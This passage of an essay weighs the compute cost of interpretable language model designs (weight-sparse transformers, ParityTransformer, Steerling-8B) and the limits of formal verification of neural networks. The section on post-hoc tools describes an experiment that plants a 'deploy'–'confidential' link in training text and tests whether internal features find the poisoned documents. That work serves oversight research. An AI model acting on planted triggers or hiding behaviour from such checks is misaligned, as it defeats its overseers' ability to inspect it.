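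Serving prices raise the same problem because they reflect cheaper chips, thinner profit margins and better methods all at once. *The Price of Progress* (2025), as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tried to isolate the effect of better methods. It looked only at open models, where competition should distort prices less, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year. A constrained design benefits automatically from cheaper chips if it runs well on them, but someone has to adapt the better methods to it.

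Suppose an analyzable architecture gets four-fifths of a tenfold yearly improvement, measured in logarithms. Its costs then fall 6.3-fold a year. It needs 15 months instead of 12 to offset a tenfold computing penalty, and the penalty itself grows to about fortyfold after three years.

The tax also slows the research that might reduce it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

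(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If every experiment on a constrained design takes ten times the compute, a fixed budget covers a tenth as many experiments, and by this formula progress slows by a factor of 2.8. The formula is only a rough assumption, and the slowdown could be smaller because researchers can do much of their work on small models, where the penalty may be lower. But far fewer people would be working on the constrained design, which would slow progress further.

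### Paying once and paying at every use

A developer pays for training once per model but pays for serving every time someone uses it:

total cost = *k*₁ × training cost + *k*₂ × number of uses × cost per use

The training and serving multipliers needn't be equal. A standard approximation for training compute is *C* = 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens in the training text. For ordinary transformers, the most efficient way to use more compute is to raise *N* and *D* in equal proportion. If the same holds for a constrained design, a tenfold training tax means about 3.2 times as many weights and 3.2 times as much text. The compute needed to process each token in use is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so serving would cost about 3.2 times as much. If serving costs fall 13-fold a year, they would take about five months to offset that increase,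 compared with 11 months for a tenfold increase. The developer could lower the serving tax further by training a smaller model on even more text.

A computing penalty can be very expensive for a leading company. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If, for illustration, half of this went to serving customers, a tenfold increase in serving costs would raise the yearly bill from $40 billion to $220 billion. The same increase for a single $1 billion training run would add $9 billion once, which would be a serious expense but one that a company of this size could pay.

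Chip supply may limit AI developers before financing does. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier computing. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, it takes two and a half years to grow tenfold. A developer that needed ten times the chips to serve the same customers would bid against companies that could earn ten times as much from each chip.

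### Chips built for dense arithmetic

Counting operations can understate the computing penalty, because chips perform some operations faster than others. Large models are trained and run mainly on GPUs and Google's TPUs, which specialize in multiplying dense matrices, large tables of numbers where nearly every entry is nonzero. These chips fetch a block of weights from memory and use each weight many times before fetching the next block.

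Chips have trouble saving time when a model's zero weights are scattered. Programmers can have the chip multiply by the zeros anyway, which saves nothing, or they can store the positions of the nonzero weights and fetch each one individually, which leaves much of the chip waiting for data. A model that keeps one weight in a hundred needs about a hundredth of the arithmetic, but if the chip does that arithmetic at a two-hundredth of its normal speed, the model takes twice as long as the dense one.

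In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) coined that term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, whether or not it is better than the alternatives. One of her examples is the capsule network, a vision design meant to handle rotated objects and part-whole relationships better than convolution does. It runs reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very poorly on GPUs and TPUs. Neural networks were also poorly suited to the available hardware for decades. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another team solved the same task with two cores and four GPUs. Some of the computing penalty on an unusual design may therefore come from the chip, and different hardware could remove that part.

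Hooker expected the next few generations of chips to correct the bias against scattered zeros, but they have done so only in part. In 2020 Nvidia added a feature that speeds up multiplication when two of every four neighboring weights are zero, but a network whose connections fall wherever training puts them doesn't fit that regular pattern. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that hardware optimized for transformers could lead the field to neglect designs that might be better in the long run, such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once. Meanwhile, the existing approach keeps expanding. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

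When Hooker wrote, a new chip typically cost $30–80 million and took two to three years to develop. Even if the price is several times higher now, it is small next to $10 billion a quarter. The development time is a bigger obstacle because, at Ho's tenfold yearly rate, the compute an ordinary model needs for a given capability falls by a factor of 100 to 1,000 while the chip is being developed. Hooker also notes that new hardware only pays off if it stays in use for more than three years, and no interpretable architecture has a market that would assure a chipmaker of that.

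### What a few months are worth

OpenAI's revenue run rate (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) grew from $13 billion in August 2025 to over $40 billion a year later, according to Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026) in *An update on AI's most important number*. If the company had been 11 months behind where it actually was, its run rate in August 2026 would have been about $14 billion. Anthropic's run rate grew even faster, from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to a reported $65 billion by the end of July 2026.

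These comparisons are crude. You and Bye distinguish growth due to better models from growth due to more people adopting existing ones, and a technical delay would mostly affect the first kind. But a company that fell behind alone would also lose customers to rivals with better models, and comparing the company with its own past leaves out that loss.

The leading models are close enough in capability that a delay of months would change their order. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on an index of general capability, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol at 162. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, the two-point lead equals less than two months of progress. An 11-month delay would have lowered the top model's score by about 13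 points to 153, nine points below the third-place model.

A model at 153 would still be useful. At the start of 2026, customers were paying OpenAI and Anthropic at a combined rate of about $30 billion a year for the models of the time, and a constrained model a year behind the frontier could do much of the same work. But ordinary models of that quality have become far cheaper, and some cost nothing to license. The best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Unless customers valued being able to examine the model, a developer that accepted a tenfold computing penalty would be trying to sell them roughly what they could run on their own computers.

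## What interpretable language models have cost in experiments

The tenfold penalty in those calculations was an assumption. Since late 2025, researchers have published figures for three interpretable language models, and the penalties range from almost none to a thousandfold. Most of the difference comes from how much of the network each design constrains.

### Transformers with almost all their weights at zero

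At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and kept most of their weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. (This is a different team from the Gao and colleagues who surveyed interpretable architectures.)

After each training step, the procedure keeps the largest weights in every weight table and sets the others to zero. It keeps all the weights at first and gradually reduces the number over the first half of training, which makes the finished models better. Each neuron ends up with only a few connections, so the model can't easily spread one concept over many neurons.

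To test readability, the team wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest part of the model, called a circuit, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average activation. The target was a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model with the same overall loss.

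One of the tasks is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes (single neurons or channels that each carry one number) and 9 edges (the nonzero weights between them). In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark, and another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. In a later layer, an attention step at the end of the string uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from there. A positive value makes a closing double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely. This is about as close as a language model has come to the rewritten `read_sensor` function, where a reviewer can follow every step.

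A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. Gao and colleagues saw that this method should fail on long lists. If the threshold were 0.15, two opening brackets among 10 tokens would average 0.2 and count as nested, but the same two among 40 tokens would average only 0.05. The full model made this mistake on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it predicted a failure that nobody had been looking for.

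Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits by hand, at about a day each, and chose them because they looked simple. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections, and the parts that the simplified description leaves out add another 1,217. The team thinks the bracket circuit would be hard to trace without data from the specific task. That would seriously limit an investigator looking for hidden behavior, who doesn't know the task in advance.

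### Why sparse weights cost so much

Gao and colleagues say their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, in both training and use, as ordinary models of comparable capability. They give no calculation for this range, but they explain in an appendix on hardware why the figure would be so large.

An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply dense matrices, and about 60 trillion in its other units. Scattered weights mostly can't use the fast units, so computing with them starts out about 16 times slower per operation. A weight that is zero now may also need to become nonzero later, so training calculates a change for every weight at every step, including the 999 in 1,000 that it will set back to zero. The developer therefore pays to train the full-sized dense network.

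Some of this inefficiency is fixable. For example, many neurons die during training and contribute nothing, and better software could skip more of the zeros. But Gao and colleagues argue that even a custom chip could never run weight-sparse models as efficiently as dense ones, because it would need extra space for the wiring that brings each weight to the right place. They expect weight-sparse models will probably never reach frontier capabilities. At Epoch AI's best guess for the rate of progress in training, a penalty of 100 to 1,000 times would mean a delay of two to three years, if sparse models benefit fully from that progress.

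Making a model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed made it both more capable and easier to read. But the team has not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Training an ordinary model and deleting most of its weights afterwards would take much less compute than training a sparse model from the start. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) tried this on vision transformers, and the circuits for recognizing particular kinds of object generally got larger. In one model, deleting the smallest 70 percent of the weights enlarged the average circuit by 3.75 percentage points, and choosing which weights to delete more carefully still enlarged it by 1.46 points. So the model probably has to be sparse during training for sparsity to simplify what it learns.

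### Readable circuits that may not be the real ones

A small circuit that performs a task isn't necessarily the one the full model uses. A researcher who replicated the OpenAI work on three simple English tasks confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but also found that the circuits can misrepresent the model.

The original task was to continue a phrase such as "when Rita was at the store" with "she" or "he". One test used a nonsense version, in which the right answer was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the original task. The full model's training would not have taught it the nonsense rule, so the search presumably built the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

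Another test used sentences with two names, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". In all the examples given to the search, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first name's gender or taking the opposite of the second's. The researcher ran the search 100 times from different starting points, and many of the 77 successful runs found a circuit that failed whenever both names had the same gender. The full model gets 81 percent of those cases right, so it can't be relying on the same rule. Some nodes also changed meaning, including one that responded to women's names in the extracted circuit and to men's names in the full model.

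Gao and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They report that the circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which requires, among other things, that the values of supposedly irrelevant nodes can be swapped for values those nodes take on other text. In their defense, they show that deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact ruins performance on the task. The model therefore needs those nodes, but they could be doing something different in the full model from what they do in the extracted circuit.

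For most of the replication, the researcher froze the excluded nodes at zero instead of at their averages, which made the circuits smaller but possibly less faithful. With averages, the circuits for the pronoun task had about 100 nodes. The criticism also applies to the search algorithm, and sparse training could still be worthwhile with a better one. Researchers who work on a related method suspect that the search picks sets of frozen nodes whose effects happen to cancel out, and they suggest freezing random or adversarially chosen subsets instead. Until someone repeats the comparison that way, the 16-fold figure is best read as a result about sparse models combined with this search algorithm. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger, because a prediction based on it held in the full model.

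*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studies the same problem using sparse models of about 416 million weights, which predict steps in computer-checked proofs. Its sparsest models keep one weight in ten, a hundred times the share kept by the sparsest OpenAI models. The paper treats the degree of sparsity as one factor that can change what researchers conclude about a circuit.

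### A bottleneck in every layer

In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) leave the weights dense and constrain the numbers that pass through them. The small network in each layer of their ParityTransformer receives only an approximation of a token's list of numbers, built from 48 entries of a dictionary with about 33,000. A sparse autoencoder does much the same thing to a finished model, but here the dictionary is part of the model's own computation, so any information the small network uses has to pass through those 48 entries.

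The obvious design has each layer learn its own dictionary, which takes a lot of memory. These dictionaries increased one model from 1.3 billion weights to 4.5 billion and made it process text about three times more slowly. With a larger dictionary, the model no longer fit on the chips as the team had set them up.

Mack and colleagues avoid storing the dictionary by calculating each entry from its number, written in binary. They assign each position in the entry a subset of the binary digits. The position gets a plus sign if its subset contains an even number of ones and a minus sign if it contains an odd number. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so a position assigned the first and second digits gets a minus, and a position assigned the first and third gets a plus. With well-chosen subsets, every pair of entries is nearly perpendicular, so they interfere little with one another. The model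 also saves time by searching in two rounds. It keeps the best 16 of the 2,048 simplest entries, then scores only the entries linked to those 16 and keeps another 32.

Mack and colleagues put the training cost at 8 to 14 times that of an ordinary model at 1.3 billion weights. They don't derive the range, but they publish the figures needed to check it:

| Size | Extra training text | Extra time per token | Total |
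|---|---|---|---|
| 205 million weights | 9.4× | 1.47× | about 14× |
| 1.3 billion weights | 6.7× | 1.22× | about 8× |

So the range seems to describe two model sizes, with the lower figure for the larger model. Two points can't establish that the penalty keeps falling with scale, and the estimate is sensitive to how well the ordinary model has been tuned. On one training schedule, the large ordinary model needed 6.8 billion tokens to come close to the ParityTransformer's loss. After the team retuned it for a fair comparison, it needed 3 billion. Using the first figure would have lowered the text penalty from 6.7 to 2.9.

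In exchange, researchers get features that the model actually uses. Mack and colleagues tried to flip the model's answers on three well-studied tasks by editing a few features, for example to make it predict "he" instead of "she" after an occupation. The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits than an ordinary model with sparse autoencoders. Its advantage was smallest on a task that depends mainly on attention, which the bottleneck doesn't cover. The team also tried putting bottlenecks before the attention steps, but the results were harder to interpret.

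The features are not easier to describe, though, so a constraint can expose the right variables without making their meaning clear. In a standard test, a language model writes a short description of each feature and then uses it to predict where the feature will be active. The ParityTransformer scored 0.80 on this test, while two kinds of sparse autoencoder scored 0.86 and 0.89.

### A concept layer just before the output

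Steerling-8B is much larger than either of these models, and its makers report the smallest penalty for interpretability. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* how their company, Guide Labs, trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens. Guide Labs sells this approach, so it has an interest in the penalty being small.

The model is a dense transformer almost all the way through. (It is a diffusion model, which fills in the masked tokens of a 64-token block in any order instead of writing from left to right.) The constraint comes at the end, where a concept layer splits the final list of numbers for each token into three parts:

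final list = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The named concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, and Guide Labs used software to label the training text with them. The model learns about three times as many unnamed concepts by itself during training. Additional loss terms train it to detect the right named concepts, keep the remainder small, and avoid storing the same information in both sets.

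A token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final list, so it splits in the same way, with no approximation. If the word "court" has a score of 5, for example, 2 might come from named concepts such as litigation, 2.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the remainder.

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of compute. They did this for diffusion models and for ordinary left-to-right transformers, and concluded that the layer adds a small, fixed offset and no growing penalty. Their main comparison uses a scaling law with no irreducible loss:

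*L*(*C*) = *A* · *C*^(−*a*)

In the reported results, adding the concept layer raised the exponent *a* from 0.060 to 0.070 for left-to-right models and from 0.053 to 0.072 for diffusion models. If the layer required a fixed multiple of compute, it would have raised *A* and left *a* unchanged. The constrained models therefore improve faster with scale, and the compute multiplier would shrink with every thousandfold increase in compute, by a factor of 2.7 for left-to-right models and 6 for diffusion models. Eventually, the constrained models would need less compute than the unconstrained ones.

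The fitted exponents are therefore consistent with a penalty that shrinks with scale. But they probably don't describe large models, as Madsen and colleagues point out. The concept library is the same size in every model, so it makes up about 89 percent of the weights in a model with a 10-million-weight backbone but only 4 percent in Steerling-8B. The smallest constrained models do badly because they are mostly library, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it is. In larger models, where this effect fades, the true exponent could match the ordinary model's or be slightly worse, in which case the penalty would grow slowly. The experiments aren't enough to determine which is true.

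A fuller formula that includes an irreducible loss doesn't settle the matter. For left-to-right models, it gives an irreducible loss of 1.86 without the concept layer and 1.19 with it. Irreducible loss is supposed to come from the text's unpredictability, so constraining the model shouldn't lower it. For diffusion models with the layer, the 90 percent confidence interval for the irreducible loss runs from 0.14 to 2.47, which is too wide to be much use.

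This formula, fitted to the small models, predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well, giving 2.61 when the actual loss was 2.72. But by the same formula, the reducible part of the loss was about 16 percent higher than expected. If that part falls as slowly with compute as it did in the small transformers of Gundlach and colleagues, closing the gap would take about five times the compute. An error that large could easily hide the penalty the experiment was supposed to measure.

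Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling-8B with other developers' models. Before instruction training, it averaged 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, while six open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute averaged 57.8 percent. Guide Labs presents this as competitive. After instruction training, Steerling averaged 33.6 percent on a different set of six benchmarks, and five open models averaged 45.4 percent. Without a comparison to an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text, it's impossible to say how much of either gap the concept layer caused. The training text also contained little math or code, and a badly chosen masking schedule lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test by about a quarter from its best before later training reversed the drop.

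### What an exact breakdown leaves out

I would be less surprised by a small cost for Steerling than by a large one — the constraint is very light.

The remainder is defined as whatever the concepts miss, so the three parts always add up to exactly the list that the transformer produced. Anyone could split an ordinary model's final list in the same way by picking some directions and calling the rest a remainder, but Guide Labs' training also makes the remainder smaller and gives the named directions a meaning. The company tried removing the remainder, which would have forced every prediction through the concepts, but Madsen and colleagues kept it because the model lost too much capability without it. The small loss of capability they report is therefore for a model whose predictions can still bypass the concepts.

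Guide Labs reports that concepts account for 88 percent of the output scores before instruction training and 89 percent after. This measure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't show how much of the score a person could interpret. It also ignores whether a contribution raises or lowers the score. If named concepts add 10 to a score, unnamed ones subtract 9 and everything else adds 1, the concepts' share by this measure is 95 percent, even though everything else supplied half of the final score of 2.

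Even a perfect breakdown of the last layer would reveal little about the dense network beneath it. If the model recommends rejecting a loan, the concept layer might show a strong contribution from "credit risk". That contribution could be based on the applicant's debts or on their postcode, and the breakdown would look the same. Guide Labs has a second tool that estimates which input words mattered. It could help detect reliance on the postcode, but it doesn't show the steps in between. Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

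Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) presents as its main finding that interpretability improves with scale. In the small models, all four of the company's measures improved with compute. For Steerling-8B, three landed close to the predictions. The fourth tracks the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, where lower is better. The overlap was 1.55, which is better than the 2.16 predicted from compute alone but two and a half times the 0.62 predicted by a second formula. That formula treats model size and training text separately, and Guide Labs says it explains the data much better. Instruction training then raised the overlap to 2.86.

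The three designs compare as follows.

| Design | Reported cost | Largest scale tested | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformers (Gao and colleagues) | 100–1,000× the compute, in training and use | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Whole circuits for a few simple tasks, if the extraction is faithful |
| ParityTransformer (Mack and colleagues) | 8–14× the training cost | 1.3 billion weights | The features that enter each layer's small network, but not the attention steps |
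| Steerling-8B (Madsen and colleagues) | Small, but not measured directly at full size | 8 billion weights | The concepts that contribute to each output score, but not how the model arrived at them |

Across these three models, the cost rises with the depth of understanding, but the teams used different data and measures, so the pattern is only suggestive. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations to train, less than a thousandth of the number used in the largest runs of 2025, and the other two models are much smaller.

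### The ordinary model with tools applied afterwards

The main alternative to all of these designs is an ordinary model analyzed with post-hoc interpretability tools. These tools don't change the model, so it loses no capability, and the developer can decide later how much analysis to pay for. In the ParityTransformer experiments, the sparse autoencoders used for comparison took about 64 hours of chip time, or $256, while training a single ParityTransformer with 1.3 billion weights took 160 hours.

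These tools already work on large commercial models. Mack and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, which reported up to 34 million interpretable features in a Claude 3 model. Researchers have since traced how such features combine to produce particular answers in production models. But Gao and colleagues note that these traces don't fully explain where attention goes, and that getting a clean result requires a new trace for each prompt. Circuits from an earlier method based on sparse autoencoders had thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

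Recent work has also cast doubt on the usual ways of scoring sparse autoencoders. Mack and colleagues report that Heap and colleagues (2025) trained them on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing, and got features that scored almost as well for interpretability as features from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of the autoencoders with noise and matched the scores of fully trained ones on several standard tests, including tests that edit the model's behavior. Madsen and colleagues add that two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points learn different features.

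These results also raise doubts about the claimed advantages of interpretable architectures, because their developers use some of the same tests to show them. The ParityTransformer's training partly addresses this problem. Its dictionary is close to random by design, but the model trains with that dictionary and learns to compute with it, whereas a sparse autoencoder's features may have no role in the model.

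In practical use, the difference has been modest so far. Mack and colleagues planted a link between the words "deploy" and "confidential" in a model's training text, then tried to find 100 of the altered documents among 12,800 clean ones by comparing the model's internal features. The ParityTransformer's own features did about as well as those from sparse autoencoders, and neither found many of the documents. The ParityTransformer did better at steering text toward a chosen subject, and its text stayed more fluent. Steerling-8B's built-in steering was no better overall than asking for the subject in the prompt. On a combined measure of relevance and fluency, it scored 1.02 before the later training stage and 1.15 after it, compared with 1.16 for prompting.

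Frontier developers still have many reasons to want to see inside their models. For example, training meant to make a model behave well might change its behavior only in situations like those it was trained on, and tests limited to those situations would miss the problem. But an interpretable architecture can't help anyone examine today's frontier models, which were built without one.

Weight-sparse models might still be useful as a post-hoc tool for explaining ordinary models. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translator between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second test, on the punctuation that ends a line of code, worked less well. For a frontier model,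 they suggest training the sparse model only on a narrow set of important situations, such as those involving deception, to limit the compute needed. The ordinary model would still serve customers, and the sparse one would only have to match it closely enough to explain its behavior in those situations.

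## Why formal verification has not reached frontier models

A correct circuit explains how a model handles the cases someone chose to study, whereas a formal proof covers every input in its specification. For neural networks, researchers most often try to prove local robustness, which means that if the network classifies a particular image correctly, no pixel change smaller than a set size will alter its answer.

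### Bounding a network with two neurons

Take a network with two neurons and one input, *x*, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Both neurons use ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

*h*₁ = ReLU(*x* + 1)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*)

output = *h*₁ − *h*₂

The task is to prove that the output is never negative. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least compute, calculates the lowest and highest value of each quantity in turn. Here *h*₁ lies between 0 and 2 and *h*₂ between 0 and 1, so the calculated output range is −1 to 2, which doesn't prove the property. But an output of −1 can't occur, because it would need *h*₁ to be 0, which happens only at *x* = −1, and *h*₂ to be 1, which happens only at *x* = 1. The calculation ignores that both neurons receive the same input.

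Splitting the range solves this. When *x* is at most 0, *h*₂ is 0, so the output equals *h*₁, which is at least 0. When *x* is at least 0, *h*₁ is at least 1 and *h*₂ is at most 1, so the output is again at least 0. This method, called branch and bound, gives a definite answer with enough time.

One split was enough because only the second neuron's input can fall on either side of zero. With *n* such undecided neurons, there can be 2^*n* cases. Each network in the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance benchmark has only 300 neurons, but if all were undecided, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers rule out most cases in large groups. Still, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that the problem is NP-complete. Every known method that always gives an answer can take exponential time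 on the hardest networks.

The alternative is a better bound. A method called CROWN encloses each undecided neuron between two straight lines. On this range *h*₂ never exceeds (*x* + 1)/2, so the output is at least

(*x* + 1) − (*x* + 1)/2 = (*x* + 1)/2

which is never negative. CROWN therefore proves the property without splitting. But the line is an approximation, and a deep network needs one for every undecided neuron in every layer, so the errors compound.

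Interval bounds get worse even faster. If each layer needlessly doubled the interval's width, forty layers would make it a trillion times too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin saw the effect in small digit classifiers when they saved memory by using interval bounds for some of CROWN's intermediate steps. The final bounds moved by less than a millionth with two layers, by about 4 to 6 with four layers, and by at least 750 with six.

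### What verifiers could prove in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the latest results from the field's annual competition. The main track had 3,373 questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, answered 94 percent of them, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows some of the benchmarks.

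| Network | Weights | Property | Answered by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | Same label for everything near a sentence | 100% |
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | Rules about which advice is allowed | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness | 61.5% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness | 80% |
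| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Robustness to changes in one pixel, several or all | 100% |

The percentages aren't comparable from row to row, because each benchmark's proposers chose the time limits and often removed easy questions. But size isn't the only obstacle. The winner settled all 18 questions about VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, yet failed on more than a third of the questions about transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Attention is harder to bound than ReLU, and the proposers had already made these transformers easier to verify by giving them only two or three layers.

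A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark is a poor test for false proofs because its proposers had removed nearly every question with a known counterexample. The organizers also recorded ten incorrect or unsupported answers from ACT on other benchmarks. Entrants don't yet have to supply a proof that a separate program can check.

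Leading developers rarely publish the size of their models, but the approximation *C* = 6*ND* gives a rough estimate. If a developer used 10²⁶ operations to train a model on 20 trillion tokens of text (an assumed figure), the model would have about 800 billion weights. That is 6,000 times as many as VGG-16 and ten million times as many as the vision transformers.

### What classifiers lose when developers train them for proof

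A developer can make proofs easier to find by training for them. In certified training, the training program calculates interval bounds for each image and uses them to estimate the worst loss that any allowed change could cause. One leading method minimizes

α × worst-case loss from the bounds + (1 − α) × loss on the worst change an attack can find

Raising α generally makes proofs easier but lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained this way, two for each row below. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness. A change of 8/255 is eight steps on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale.

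| Images | Largest change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 2/255 | 83.5–85.4% | 60.3–66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2–57.7% | 34.6–35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds) | 1/255 | 41.2–41.9% | 27.8–28.4% |

Ordinary classifiers classify more than 95 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so certified training lowers accuracy by about ten points for the smaller change and nearly forty for the larger one. The need for proof explains only part of this loss, because networks trained to resist attacks without a verifier also lose accuracy.

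Some of the gap between the last two columns comes from the verifier. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller change, the wider network was more accurate but had lower certified accuracy. The verifier ran out of time on 14 percent of images for the wider network, compared with 7 percent for the narrower one, and some of those images may well be robust.

Progress has also been slower than it looked. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned the main methods equally carefully and found that recent advances were much smaller than the original papers suggested, especially for larger changes to the input.

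Another approach builds the guarantee into the architecture. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews ten years of networks designed to limit how much their outputs can change when the input changes. If no score can change by more than *L* times the size of the input change, and the top answer leads the runner-up by *m*, then any input change smaller than *m*/(2*L*) leaves the answer the same. With an *L* of 1 and a lead of 0.4, no change smaller than 0.2 can alter the answer. Checking this takes a single run of the network. Multiplying the limits of an ordinary network's layers gives a valid *L*, but it is usually too large to be useful, so the design has to keep each layer's limit low.

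*LipNeXt* (2026) describes versions of these networks with billions of weights. But more computing has not removed the verifiability tax, which is the performance lost by choosing a design that allows formal verification. As the LipNeXt models grew, their ordinary accuracy kept rising while their certified accuracy fell, which the paper attributes to small datasets. Standard attention layers have no overall limit on how much a change in the input can change the output, so the method doesn't carry over directly to the transformers that frontier developers use.

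### Verifying pieces of a language model

Verifiers can handle parts of a language model. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) applied them to single layers of GPT-2, released in 2019, and of newer open models with up to about 2 billion weights. The aim was to find out how far a sparse autoencoder, or a similar post-hoc tool, could stray from the layer it is supposed to explain when someone rewords a sentence, not to prove the models safe. Training the autoencoder with the verifier in mind cut the proven maximum error by about 90 percent.

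Ladner and Althoff estimated the range of inputs to each layer from samples, because bounds carried through the whole model would often have been too loose to use. They hope to join the layers into one proof by showing that every possible output of one layer falls within the range already checked for the next. For one GPT-2 layer, the checked range was about five times too small.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that verification bounds are already loose in GPT-2's second layer, where CROWN could certify only 0.2 percent of 480 queries about attention, even for very small changes to the input. Even a new method designed for attention certified only 47.9 percent. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) instead proposes relating kinds of transformer to simpler abstract machines that mathematicians already know how to analyze.

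Sometimes the property to be verified is false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced one word in a sentence with a synonym, GPT-2's prediction for the next word changed 21 percent of the time. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, since synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing. Deciding which changes were errors would require a rule for when the prediction is allowed to change.

### Nobody has a formal statement of "harmless"

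The safeNLP benchmark shows what a formal property of language looks like today. One of its two datasets contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other contains medical queries. For each sentence, the researchers generated paraphrases, used a language model to turn each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, and found the smallest box containing those lists. The verifier has to prove that a tiny classifier gives every point in the box the same label as the original sentence.

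The two best tools resolved all 1,080 questions, and the property was false in 662 of them, although the researchers had trained the classifiers to be robust within such boxes. Even a successful proof guarantees little about language, because the box contains points that match no sentence and may leave out paraphrases that nobody generated. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers or show that the label was right.

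For a general chatbot, the specification would have to define which answers are harmless. The text alone doesn't determine this, because the same paragraph about drug doses could help a nurse and endanger someone planning an overdose. A developer could train a second network to recognize harmful answers, and then prove that the chatbot never produces an answer that the second network flags. But the proof would depend on the second network's classifications, including the wrong ones.

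No one knows which theorem would prove that a chatbot is harmless, so faster provers wouldn't be enough to satisfy a law that demanded such a proof. Verification tools are improving quickly, partly because of AI. For example, two researchers used Anthropic's Claude to build Vibecheck in two months, and it took second place in the 2026 verification competition.

### Guaranteed safe AI

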